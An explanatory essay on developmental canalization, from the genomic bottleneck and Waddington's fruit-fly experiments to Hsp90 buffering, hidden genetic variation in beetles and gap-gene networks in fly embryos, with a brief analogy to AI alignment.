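# Developmental canalization and the reliable emergence of human motivations

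## What canalization means and why a small genome raises the question

Canalization is the buffering of development so that a trait comes out much the same despite a given range of genetic or environmental disturbance. Conrad Hal Waddington, a British embryologist and geneticist, introduced the term in 1942. He held that natural selection adjusts development to produce "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions", a line that *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* quotes from his paper. A similar idea had appeared independently in a Russian work of 1938.

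Waddington worked mostly on bodies, and he tested the idea by breeding fruit flies under heat and chemical stress, but it applies just as well to what people want. Children raised in a fishing village and children raised in a tower block learn different languages and manners, but nearly all of them come to feel hunger, love the people who look after them and want friends. A species-typical motivation is a drive or attachment that nearly all normally reared members of a species develop. The genome is the obvious source of the brain circuits behind these motivations, but it seems much too small to account for them.

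### How much a genome can hold

DNA is a string of four kinds of base, so each position carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs (*The complete sequence of a human genome* counts 3,054,815,472 in a cell line without a Y chromosome), so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Everyone carries two copies, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

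The 775 megabytes are an upper bound. Repeats make up 53.9% of the complete sequence, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, and repetition lowers its information content. Many bases may also have no important function. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports an estimate that selection has kept at least 11.6% of the genome, about 332 million bases, largely unchanged across mammals. At 2 bits per base, that is 83 megabytes. The functional total is probably higher, because a comparison across mammals can miss DNA that acquired its function recently in one lineage. But the same DNA also has to build the liver, the skeleton and the rest of the body.

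The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron takes log<sub>2</sub>(86 × 10<sup>9</sup>), or about 36 bits, so a list giving the target of every synapse needs 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is 450 terabytes, roughly 580,000 times what the genome could hold. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) made this argument with slightly rounder numbers and named the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, a little above what his own figures give. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put it at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone.

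Some of these inputs are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the 86 billion figure comes from four brains, and that the two available studies support averages from 61 to 99 billion. This hardly matters here, because the number of bits needed to name a target changes by less than one across that range. The number of synapses matters more. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, uses published estimates of 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, and at the top of that range a full record of which terminal meets which would take 18 petabytes. *Lost in translation* considers a deliberately low estimate of one bit per synapse, which still comes to about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

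So the genome cannot list every connection in the brain, but it may still contain enough information to build one. The 450-terabyte figure assumes a naive encoding that treats every connection as independent of the others. A simple rule can replace a long list, as "alternate the colours" replaces a 64-entry description of a chessboard. Similarly, Zador gives the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, which can wire a grid of any size. Much of the detail in a real brain also differs from person to person, so the genome does not have to specify it. Some animals have so few neurons that even a full list would fit in the genome. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a table of all their possible connections would take about 90,000 bits, compared with some 200 million in the worm's genome.

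Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, reject the popular comparison of the genome to a blueprint, because parts of DNA don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. A recipe is closer, because it sets up conditions in which chemistry and physics produce most of the result, without the cook having to write those processes down. They instead compare the genome to a generative model in machine learning, a compressed set of variables that a decoder unpacks into a new example of a type, such as a new picture of a horse. In an embryo the cells are the decoder, and at each stage they build the machinery for the next.

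Shuvaev and colleagues tried a small version of this. They used an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connection weights to recognise handwritten digits, and gave each of its neurons a binary tag. A second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, took the tags of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the result, and regenerated the large network from the small one. In the end, the small network could produce a large one that read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression without loss of performance in recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back on itself.

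A compact specification, meaning instructions much smaller than a full description of the system they produce, can therefore yield a working system. It is less clear how far this result applies to brains. The compression was 322-fold, far less than 580,000-fold, and the method is not a realistic model of how embryos grow. The head start was also narrow, since the pre-wired network learned to sort pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights.

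### Flat and steep reaction norms

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the traits it ends up with, such as wing veins or a liking for company. A reaction norm is the curve of phenotypes that one genotype produces across a range of environments. In an invented example, copies of plant A grown at 15, 20 and 25 °C reach 50, 51 and 50 centimetres, while copies of plant B reach 30, 50 and 70. A's reaction norm is almost flat, and B's climbs 4 centimetres per degree. Someone who grew both plants only at 20 °C would see almost no difference between them.

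Plant A's height shows environmental canalization because the same genotype grows to much the same height in several environments. Genetic canalization is insensitivity to differences in genes. *The phenotypic variance gradient* explains that experimenters test for it by raising different genotypes in the same environment. A trait can have one kind of canalization without the other. If twenty genetically different strains all grew to 30, 50 and 70 centimetres as plant B does, their height would be canalized against those genetic differences but would still depend heavily on temperature.

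That dependence is plasticity, a genotype's capacity to produce different phenotypes in different environments. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* describes plasticity and canalization as opposites, which is right for a single trait facing a single kind of disturbance, but a whole organism has both. Jordan and Miska (2023), in *Canalisation and plasticity on the developmental manifold of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tracked the growth of worms across various genotypes and conditions and found that it varied along relatively few dimensions. The worms' development could be plastic in some directions while remaining canalized in others.

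A trait can vary little without being canalized. Green, Fish and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness*, draw on a definition by Günter Wagner and colleagues that separates how strongly a disturbance affects development from how often it occurs. Plants of type B would all be the same height in a valley where the temperature never changed. Likewise, nearly all children love their caregivers, but that does not by itself show that this love is canalized, because nearly all children have caregivers. Testing for canalization requires a perturbation, which is a change to the genes or surroundings, made or observed to see whether the outcome changes.

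Even then, the answer holds only for the range tested, so a description of a trait as robust is incomplete unless it states what the trait is robust to and up to how much. Green and colleagues lowered the activity of *Fgf8*, a gene important in facial development, by varying amounts in mice. The face kept its normal shape as long as activity stayed above about 40% of the usual level, but below that the buffering failed.

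### Waddington's landscape

Waddington also illustrated the idea with a picture, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Epigenetic Landscape* traces to a sketch by the artist John Piper of a river running into a delta. The familiar version, in Waddington's 1957 book *The Strategy of the Genes*, shows a ball at the top of a hillside with valleys that fork on the way down. The ball's position is the state of a cell or embryo, its descent is development, and the valleys at the foot of the hill are the possible end states. If something knocks the ball a little way up the side of its valley, the slope returns it to the valley's course. Waddington called this homeorhesis, a return to a path, by analogy with homeostasis, a return to a fixed state. A harder knock sends the ball over the ridge into another valley. Near a fork the ground is nearly flat and chance can determine which way the ball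 goes, so even identical twins, who start on the same hillside, may end in different valleys.

A companion drawing shows the underside of the hill, where ropes run from the surface down to pegs that represent genes. Many genes pull on any one spot, and each gene pulls on many spots, so losing one gene may barely change the slope.

Waddington himself called the picture "rough and ready", in a passage that the University of Edinburgh's library quotes, and warned against reading it rigorously. Later biologists have identified specific faults. *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) notes that some mature cells can turn directly into another mature type, which in the picture means crossing between valleys at the bottom of the hill. *From static definitions to dynamic landscapes* describes signals from outside the cell that lower the ridges, so the ground can change shape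 while the ball is rolling. *Attractors are less stable than their basins* finds that, in simplified on-off models of gene networks, the settled states are easier to dislodge than the states on the way to them, so a deep valley may not be a secure resting place.

Waddington's landscape also faces a mathematical objection. If *z* is the state of a cell and *F*(*z*) is its rate of change, then strictly speaking a landscape exists only if *F* is the downhill slope of some height function *U*, so that *F*(*z*) = −∇*U*(*z*). Many systems do not meet this condition. A chemical cycle that keeps returning to its starting point cannot be a ball rolling downhill, because the ball would have to roll back up to return to where it started. *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) therefore recommends working with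 *F* directly, as a field of arrows giving the direction of change from every state. This keeps the useful part of Waddington's idea, because the arrows can still converge on an attractor, a state or cycle that the system approaches from many starting points.

### Experience that development relies on

The environment supplies things that development needs, though the picture of the ball shows it mainly as a source of knocks. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) states the general principle that if a process depends on some cue, and the environment comes to provide that cue, the genome no longer has to. A species' expected environment is the set of conditions that were reliably present while it evolved and that its development relies on. Relying on these conditions leaves the genome with less to store, but development can fail if a cue is absent.

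Researchers now use a distinction that the neuroscientist William Greenough and colleagues drew between experience-expectant and experience-dependent development. Experience-expectant development relies on input that nearly every member of the species gets, such as patterned light. The brain produces surplus synapses in advance, and the input determines which survive. In experience-dependent development, the brain stores information particular to one individual's life, such as the layout of a neighbourhood or the words of a language.

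Vision is an example of the expectant kind. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* reports that in rhesus macaques, the rapid production of synapses in the primary visual cortex begins two months before birth and ends about two months after. The rate is the same in monkeys born early, whose eyes are exposed to light sooner, so the surplus forms independently of the visual experience that later prunes it. But if one eye gets no input during this time, connections from the other eye take over its share of the cortex, a change that *Use it and/or lose it* describes as difficult to reverse. A sensitive period is a stretch of development like this one, in which a particular experience has an unusually large or lasting effect.

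The two kinds of development often work together. In Zador's example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces on first exposure, but which individuals a monkey learns to recognise depends on whom it meets. Other behaviour depends much less on upbringing. Zador also cites deer mice, whose closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and layouts. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. To an observer, a preference that needs the right input can look as reliable as a habit that needs almost none, as long as the input keeps arriving.

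### Reliable outcomes and good ones

The development of human motives also bears on AI alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Nobody can write out what a good agent should do in every situation, just as a genome can't list every synapse. But if a compact genome and an ordinary upbringing reliably produce human motives, a compact specification and suitable training might reliably produce good values in an AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the genome as a compressed encoding of ancestral experience, which development unpacks into the brain's initial wiring. Whether the analogy holds depends partly on how human motives develop and on what happens when genes or surroundings change.

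Canalization concerns how little an outcome varies, and a bad outcome can vary as little as a good one. Zador lists the problems that innate behaviour has to solve as feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. Selection favoured whatever solved them well enough to leave descendants, and a readiness to fight can serve that end as well as affection does. Waddington's hillside allows for this too. *The Logic of Monsters* recounts a version in which the ball usually follows the main valley to a normal animal but sometimes drifts into a side valley and produces a mutant form. The side valley also has walls, which steer development towards the abnormal form once the ball is in it.

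## Fruit flies under heat and chemical stress: the variation that development hides

Waddington tested his idea on the posterior crossvein, a small vein in the wing of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It is one of two short crossveins that join the long veins running down the wing, and in an ordinary stock practically every fly has both. In an experiment reported in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he disturbed the development of the posterior crossvein and bred from the flies that responded.

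### The crossveinless experiment

Waddington started with a wild stock from Edinburgh in which no fly lacked the posterior crossvein under normal conditions. A fly larva turns into an adult inside a hard case, and he heated the pupae to 40 °C for four hours when the case was 17 to 23 hours old. The crossvein was damaged in 747 of the 2,213 flies in the first batch (33.8%). He counted any break as "crossveinless", from a small gap to the loss of the whole vein. Geneticists call such a fly a phenocopy, because it looks like a known mutant without carrying the mutation.

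Waddington then bred two lines and heated the pupae of both in every generation. In the upward line he bred only from flies whose crossvein had failed, and in the downward line only from flies whose crossvein had survived the heat. Progress was uneven at first. He found that pupae were most sensitive at 21 to 23 hours, so from the fifth generation he treated them only at that age.

| Generation | Heated flies with a damaged crossvein, upward line | Heated flies with a damaged crossvein, downward line |
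|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 21 | 96.9% | 27.0% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

The better-timed heat probably caused much of the jump between generations 3 and 5 in both lines. The downward line rebounded after generation 16 and then fell again, and Waddington could not explain why.

In each generation of the upward line, Waddington also left some pupae unheated. For 13 generations these all grew into flies with normal wings. In generation 14 a few had a damaged crossvein, and by generation 16 the share was 1–2%. He mated the affected flies with each other, selected among their descendants, and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had a damaged crossvein at 25 °C without heat shock. He called this genetic assimilation, the process by which selection makes a trait first produced by an environmental shock appear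 without the shock.

The new trait was still sensitive to temperature. In the same four lines, 99% to 100% of flies raised at 18 °C had a damaged crossvein, so a defect that began as a response to heat had become more common in the cool. Waddington saw no contradiction, since a brief shock at 40 °C need not affect a pupa the same way as a steady temperature within the normal range. He had predicted that selection would buffer the new trait as it had buffered the old one, but these wings show little sign of it. Within each line, the damage ranged from a small gap to complete loss, far more variation than the normal crossvein had shown.

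### Why this is not inheritance of acquired characters

The ancestors of Waddington's flies lost a vein under heat, and his flies lost it without heat. His explanation requires only selection among genes that the stock already had, though the result looks like a case of the theory associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in which changes that a parent undergoes during its life pass to its offspring.

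On Waddington's account, the flies in the original stock differed genetically in how easily heat could disrupt the vein, but at normal temperatures they all formed it. Such differences are called cryptic genetic variation because they have no visible effect until buffering weakens. Heating the flies let him identify the more susceptible ones. By breeding from these, he combined more and more of the variants that weaken the vein, until it failed to form even without heat.

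The downward line is good evidence for this. Those flies received the same heat in every generation, but after 16 generations far fewer of them responded to it. If heat itself had made the defect heritable, the defect should have become more common in both lines.

Waddington also considered whether the heat had caused new mutations. His crosses showed that many genes contributed to the trait, and that regions all along the X chromosome were involved, so a single mutation could not account for it. Many mutations would have had to arise and spread within a few generations, and because he bred from large numbers of flies, each would have had to occur in a fair number of them at once. A missing crossvein also does not protect a fly from heat. Waddington picked it arbitrarily from several deformities that the heat produced, and he expected selecting for another would have worked about as well.

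A further experiment gave a result that could not be mistaken for Lamarckian inheritance. *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation* (Nanjundiah, 2010) describes how Waddington studied another trait, a second pair of wings that some flies grow after exposure to ether vapour early in development. He split each family in two and exposed only one half. The exposed half showed which families responded most strongly, and he bred the next generation from the unexposed brothers and sisters in those families. The extra wings still became hereditary, although none of the flies' ancestors had been exposed to ether. Cattle breeders use the same method when they choose a bull because his sisters give a lot of milk.

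### A threshold model

A simple model shows how selection can do this. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates from Waddington's data. Suppose that each fly has some tendency to lose the crossvein, that many genes and small accidents add up to produce it, and that it follows a bell curve across the population. The vein fails only in flies whose tendency exceeds a fixed threshold. Measure the tendency in standard deviations, set the starting mean at 0, and put the threshold at 3. Then the share of flies with a damaged vein is

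*P*(*Z* > 3) = 0.13%,

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. Now suppose that heat raises every fly's tendency by 2.75. The threshold is then only 0.25 above the mean, and the share rises to *P*(*Z* > 0.25), or 40%. The heat has not changed any genes. If selection moves the untreated mean up by 2, the threshold is 1 above it, and *P*(*Z* > 1) = 16% of flies lose the vein with no heat at all.

| Shift in the mean due to selection | Affected without heat | Affected with heat |
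|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 77% |
| 2 | 16% | 96% |

The middle row is close to what Waddington saw when damaged crossveins first appeared in untreated flies. In generation 14, 79% of heated flies had a damaged crossvein, and two generations later 85% of heated flies and 1–2% of unheated flies did. In his four best lines, 67% to 95% of flies had the damage without heat, which would need a total shift of about 3.4 to 4.6 standard deviations. Selection can move a population that far beyond its original range because it brings together combinations of variants that were extremely rare at the start.

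The model also shows why heat made selection so much easier. Without heat, only about 1 fly in 740 shows the trait, which leaves a breeder almost nothing to select. Heat raises that to 2 in 5. Waddington similarly suggested that the effects of the genes involved add up but never reached the threshold in the original stock. The model simplifies real development by assuming that heat affects every fly equally and that the spread stays the same during selection.

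### How wide the buffered zone is

Researchers can also use thresholds to measure canalization. Nearly every fruit fly has exactly four large bristles on its scutellum, a small plate at the back of the thorax. The geneticist J. M. Rendel studied these bristles using scute, a mutation that removes some of them and so exposes differences hidden by the normal count of four. *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* (Milton, Ulane and Rutherford, 2006) credits Rendel with rigorous evidence that a series of thresholds holds the count at even numbers. The count goes up in steps as the underlying tendency to make bristles rises, and a very wide range of that tendency produces four bristles.

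The width of the flat zone can be calculated from the rare flies that don't have four bristles. If 0.3% of flies have fewer than four and 0.3% have more, then on a bell curve each edge of the zone must lie 2.75 standard deviations from the mean, making the zone 5.5 standard deviations wide. Milton and her co-authors used their own flies to estimate a width of 5.5 to 6.5 standard deviations. The number of bristles on the side of the thorax, by contrast, varies freely. Normal flies in the same experiment had about 19 of them, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a change of about 0.6 standard deviations adds or removes one. The flat zone at four scutellar bristles is about ten times as wide.

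### Hsp90 and the deformed flies

Waddington's experiments showed that development hides genetic differences but did not identify what hides them. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist, then at the University of Chicago, proposed the protein Hsp90 (heat shock protein 90) as a candidate. Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes and keeps them from clumping together.

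Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, explain how the chaperone Hsp90 might affect a fly's shape. Hsp90 makes up as much as 1–2% of the soluble protein even in unstressed cells. It usually binds proteins that pass signals within and between cells during development, and holds them in an almost finished state until a signal arrives. Heat and other stresses damage many other proteins, which then tie up the available Hsp90. Cells respond by making more chaperones, but under severe stress they may not make enough, and developmental signals weaken.

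Rutherford and Lindquist lowered Hsp90 directly. Flies with two defective copies of the Hsp90 gene die early, but flies with one working copy have about half the normal Hsp90 activity and usually grow into fertile adults. According to Science News' *Evolutionary Shocker?*, about 5% of these flies were visibly abnormal. Some had misshapen or missing eyes, and others had stubby wings, deformed legs or antennae in the wrong place. Flies raised on food containing geldanamycin, a drug that blocks Hsp90, had offspring with similar defects.

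The mixture of deformities depended on the flies' ancestry, which suggests that they were not simply the direct effect of too little Hsp90. Lindquist told Harvard Magazine that flies from England had odd legs, while flies from California had odd eyestalks. Rutherford and Lindquist then bred from the deformed flies. According to *Hsp90 Inhibitors and the Reduction of Anti-Cancer Drug Resistance*, after several generations nearly all the flies in the selected lines had the deformity, even when they had normal Hsp90 again. Waddington had seen the same sequence using heat instead of a defective gene.

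Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor, after the electrical component that stores and releases charge. They proposed that genetic variants build up unseen while Hsp90 is plentiful, and that stress then exposes them to natural selection. Lindquist and other colleagues later found much the same in the mustard plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Blocking Hsp90 with a drug changed the shape or colour of leaves in some plants and gave others hairier roots. Within one plant line, growth at 27 °C instead of 22 °C altered the same trait as the drug did.

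A 2024 study by Snir and colleagues, summarised in Interactive Fly's *Heat shock protein 83*, later connected Hsp90 to Waddington's ether experiments as well. It found that ether damages proteins in the egg, which diverts Hsp90 from its usual work. Ether also weakens chemical marks that help keep genes active, but less so at genes for wing development, and the organs that normally become small balancing stalks later begin to turn into wings. Lowering Hsp90 made this transformation more common. Flies with reduced doses of both Hsp90 and *trithorax*, a gene that helps place the marks, could grow the extra wings without ether.

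### Whether Hsp90 evolved as a buffer

A protein can buffer development without having evolved to do so. Lindquist never claimed that Hsp90 arose to help species evolve, and told Science News that any such effect was "accidental". But Hsp90 could still have evolved to keep development steady, and a partial test is to look at which traits it protects. A protein shaped by selection as a general buffer should reduce variation in most important traits and rarely increase it.

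Milton and colleagues crossed flies carrying a defective copy of the Hsp90 gene to nine inbred lines from a wild population. They measured seven traits in 450 male offspring with the defect and 450 almost identical brothers without it. The defect had its strongest effects on the two kinds of bristle that normally vary least. It raised the number of flies with an abnormal scutellar bristle count from 8 to 35 and doubled the number with an abnormal count on the thorax as a whole. It had little effect on variation between flies in wing size or in three kinds of bristle that normally vary more. The left and right wings also stayed closely matched in size with or without full Hsp90, so something else must keep them matched.

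The effect was reversed in one of the nine lines, where 10% of the flies with normal Hsp90 had an abnormal scutellar count, compared with 2% of those with the defect. This can happen because the flat zone has both a lower and an upper edge. Reducing Hsp90 weakens the signals, which can push the bristle count out of the zone in a fly whose signals are already weak, but can bring it back into the zone in a fly whose signals are too strong.

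Milton and her co-authors concluded that Hsp90 is probably not an evolved "canalization gene". It works with nearly 200 signalling proteins, so lowering it disturbs many developmental pathways at once, and the effects appear in traits with sharp thresholds. On this view, the flat zones come from how genes interact in each pathway. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* lists many other molecules that keep variation hidden, including other chaperones and the small RNA molecules that regulate genes. This suggests that whole gene networks buffer development, with Hsp90 as one widely connected part.

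*Hsp90 depletion goes wild* distinguishes a narrow reading of the 1998 results, in which Hsp90 simply helps organisms withstand mutations, from an expansive one, in which its depletion under stress helps a species adapt. Critics have made two main objections to the expansive reading, and Rutherford and colleagues answered both. One is that selection is unlikely to favour a mechanism for evolving faster, because the deformities harm most individuals and benefit very few. They replied that this concerns the mechanism's origin, and that Hsp90 could affect evolution even as a by-product of its other work.

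The other objection is that the exposed traits are too deformed for any environment to favour. The reply rests on an experiment. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) describes selecting six closely related lines for or against a deformed eye, until the share of affected flies differed by as much as 120-fold. The lines showed no measurable difference in survival, lifespan or competitive success. This shows that the deformity need not greatly reduce fitness in a laboratory, where flies have food and no predators. It does not show a benefit, and the experiment came from the laboratory of a scientist who helped propose the hypothesis.

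### New mutations and inherited marks

Stress may sometimes create the variants, whereas the capacitor idea requires them to be in the population beforehand. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* reports that reducing Hsp90 in flies activated transposons, stretches of DNA that can move to new positions in the genome. A transposon that lands in a gene can disable it, and offspring inherit the damage. If transposons land in different places depending on a fly's genetic background, this could explain why different stocks develop different deformities. In 2017 Laura Fanti and colleagues repeated Waddington's heat experiments and used DNA sequencing to trace the altered wings to small deletions and to transposons that the heat had activated.

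So Waddington was too quick to dismiss new mutations, but they probably don't explain his whole result. His two lines already differed by the third generation, when each contained more than 2,000 flies. A new mutation normally starts in a single fly and would have had little time to spread. Existing variants could have produced the early response and new mutations could have added to it later, but his data can't distinguish their effects.

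There is also evidence for a cause outside the DNA sequence. *Evidence for an Epigenetic Mechanism by which Hsp90 Acts as a Capacitor* (2002) used a strain of flies so inbred that it had very little genetic variation to expose, yet altered flies still appeared when Hsp90 was low. The proposed explanation is epigenetic, meaning that the flies inherited a change in how their cells package and use DNA rather than in the sequence itself.

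### Small eyes in flour beetles

To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed to find the gene behind a trait that Hsp90 had hidden. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues did this in the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* (*HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, 2025). They began with a genetically varied population descended from beetles caught in Croatia in 2010. They injected male pupae with RNA that suppresses the main Hsp90 gene, then mated the adults with untreated females. Many offspring had malformed legs, but the defects were not hereditary.

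The hereditary trait appeared one generation later, when 32 of 757 grandchildren had unusually small eyes, which nobody had seen in this population before. All 32 came from two of the 15 families, where they made up 26% and 29% of the beetles. That is close to the quarter expected when both parents carry one copy of a recessive variant, which shows only in beetles that inherit it from both parents. Sayed's team also fed larvae a drug that blocks Hsp90, and small eyes appeared again in 5.1% of the offspring at the high dose and in 0.6% and 1% of the grandchildren in two repeats. Adults with the trait had eyes 44% of the normal size, with about three-quarters fewer of the small units that make up an insect's eye.

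The trait persisted without further treatment. Small-eyed beetles from the injected line and the drug-treated line had only small-eyed offspring when crossed, so the same gene was almost certainly responsible in both. After 51 generations, the researchers compared the DNA of small-eyed and normal-eyed beetles and linked the trait in both lines to the same short region of one chromosome. This region contains *atonal*, a gene that insects need to form light-sensing cells. Suppressing *atonal* in normal larvae produced the same small eyes in 41% to 74% of adults, depending on the experiment. None of the differences within *atonal* itself would change its protein, so the variant probably lies in nearby DNA that controls the gene's activity.

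These results favour a variant that was already in the population, because a transposon is unlikely to have landed in the same place in separate experiments. Hsp90 is also directly linked to *atonal*. Cutting the Hsp90 gene's activity by about half in larvae reduced *atonal* activity by about 70%. Still, a rare recessive variant can stay hidden without Hsp90 because few beetles inherit two copies, so buffering may have been only part of what hid it. Epigenetic effects seem to matter too, since drugs that alter DNA packaging restored normal eyes in 24% to 33% of the offspring of small-eyed beetles, depending on the line and the drug.

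The fitness test compared small-eyed and normal-eyed siblings. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, they had about the same number of offspring, averaging 21.0 per small-eyed pair and 20.4 per normal-eyed pair. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3, about a third more than the 18.3 of normal-eyed pairs. Sayed and colleagues suggest that smaller eyes may reduce stress from light in a beetle that prefers the dark. This result supports the capacitor idea more strongly than the fly experiments did, because a trait that appeared when Hsp90 was low was useful in at least one environment. But this is one trait in one artificial environment, and most traits that appear in animals when Hsp90 fails are harmful.

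### Uniform populations with hidden differences

Flies that look alike can therefore differ in how they will respond to a stress they have not yet experienced. The threshold model illustrates how large this hidden difference can be. If one stock's mean tendency to lose the vein is 3 standard deviations below the threshold and another's is 4 below, about 1 fly in 740 loses the vein in the first stock and 1 in 32,000 in the second under normal conditions. Someone who inspected a few hundred flies from each would probably find nothing wrong with either stock. If heat then raises the tendency by 2.75 standard deviations in both, 40% of the first stock and 11% of the second lose the vein.

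Such differences can also appear in several traits at once, because the traits depend on some of the same machinery. In the flies with low Hsp90, the two most stable bristle counts both became more sensitive to genes, small differences in surroundings and chance. Even individuals with the same mutation can respond differently. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes a mutation in the worm *C. elegans* that deforms about 70% of the embryos that happen to have little Hsp90, but does much less harm to those with a lot.

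If motivations develop in a similar way, children who all want company in ordinary homes may differ genetically in how easily they would lose that desire under harsher conditions. Their behaviour at home would not reveal this difference.

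## Gene networks that settle on the same pattern

If Hsp90 is only one well-connected part of the buffering, an account of canalization has to explain how a whole gene network absorbs disturbances. Biologists have measured this most closely in fruit-fly embryos, during about the first three hours after fertilisation.

The mother deposits RNA for a protein called Bicoid at the end of the egg that will become the head. The embryo makes the protein from this RNA, and the protein spreads towards the tail, becoming scarcer with distance. Bicoid activates several of the gap genes, which divide the embryo into broad bands. They are named for the gap in the body when one of them is missing. One gap gene, *hunchback*, is active in the front half of the embryo, and its activity drops sharply near the middle.

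On the simplest explanation, a nucleus turns *hunchback* on if the local concentration of Bicoid is above some threshold *c*. If the concentration is *A* at the head and falls exponentially over a characteristic distance λ, it equals *A*e<sup>−*x*/λ</sup> at distance *x*, and the boundary should form at

*x* = λ ln(*A*/*c*).

Vennettilli, Ramachandran and Mugler (2025), in *Near-critical gene expression in embryonic boundary precision*, take λ to be 120 micrometres and the spacing between nuclei to be 8.5 micrometres. An embryo with 10% more Bicoid than average would therefore form its boundary 120 × ln 1.1, or about 11 micrometres, further back, a shift of more than one nucleus.

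### How the embryo corrects for differences in Bicoid

In *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, Manu, Surkova and colleagues (2009) compared variation in Bicoid with variation in the boundaries of gene expression downstream. In 88 preserved embryos, the point where Bicoid crossed the threshold had a standard deviation of 4.6% of the egg's length, while the *hunchback* boundary had one of only 1.0%. Some of the 4.6% is measurement error, because microscope settings differ between batches of preserved embryos. An earlier study of live embryos found about 2%, so the *hunchback* boundary probably varies about half as much as the Bicoid signal.

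To find out what keeps the pattern stable, the researchers built a computer model of four gap genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* and *knirps*, in a row of nuclei. They fitted the model to average measurements using one typical Bicoid profile, then ran it once with each of the 88 real profiles.

| *hunchback* boundary | Standard deviation (% of egg length) |
|---|---|
| Normal embryos, just before the body starts to fold | 1.0 |
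| Model with 88 real Bicoid profiles | 1.3 |
| Same model, with the other gap genes' effects on *hunchback* switched off | 4.3 |
| Normal embryos, slightly younger | 1.1 |
| Embryos of that age without *Krüppel* and *knirps* | 2.2 |

In the model, the boundary forms where activation by Bicoid balances repression by the proteins of *Krüppel* and *knirps*, which are more plentiful further back. Extra Bicoid pushes the boundary towards the tail, where stronger repression limits the shift. This implied that the boundary would vary more in embryos without either repressor. Manu and colleagues bred such embryos, and the variation doubled. Removing only one of the genes had no such effect, so each can apparently make up for the loss of the other.

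The gap genes must repress one another to divide the embryo into separate bands. The same interactions also provide the correction, so the genome does not need extra instructions for measuring Bicoid and compensating for errors. A short set of genetic instructions can therefore produce a reliable outcome without listing each possible disturbance.

The model also handled differences in egg size. Fly eggs vary in length by 10–20%, and *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* (2023) reports that all 13 gap-gene boundaries keep their proportional positions. Bicoid's gradient does not stretch to fit the egg, so some theorists had proposed an undiscovered second signal from the tail. In the model, six boundaries kept their proportional positions without a second signal.

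More recent experiments suggest that Bicoid alone is more informative than the figures from preserved embryos imply. Wieschaus (2026), in *Maternal patterning in early Drosophila embryos*, bred embryos in which Bicoid was the only graded signal from the mother. Boundaries in the front of these embryos had a positional error of 1.8% of egg length, not much worse than the normal 1.2%, although the rearmost boundary he measured had an error of 4%. He then removed *hunchback* and *knirps* as well. The bands of *Krüppel* and *giant* activity shifted slightly, but their positions did not become more variable, which suggests that those two genes are not essential for correcting errors.

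The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different pairs of genes and measured different boundaries. *Krüppel* and *giant* repress each other strongly, and both were still present in Wieschaus's embryos. He cautions that he had too few embryos for a detailed analysis of precision. The evidence that mutual repression steadies the *hunchback* boundary still holds, but it is not yet known how much of the whole pattern's precision depends on this repression.

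### Attractors and basins

The state of a nucleus in the model is a list of four protein concentrations. An attractor is a state to which nearby states return, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it, like the ground that drains into one of Waddington's valleys.

Manu, Surkova and colleagues (2009) looked for attractors in a companion paper, *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm*. In a nucleus towards the front of the embryo, they found that initial differences in each protein shrank about 20-fold by the time the body began to fold, because the nucleus was close to an attractor by then. A nucleus further back was still far from any attractor at that point, but the differences had shrunk about tenfold as different starting states converged on a common path, which is close to what Waddington meant by homeorhesis.

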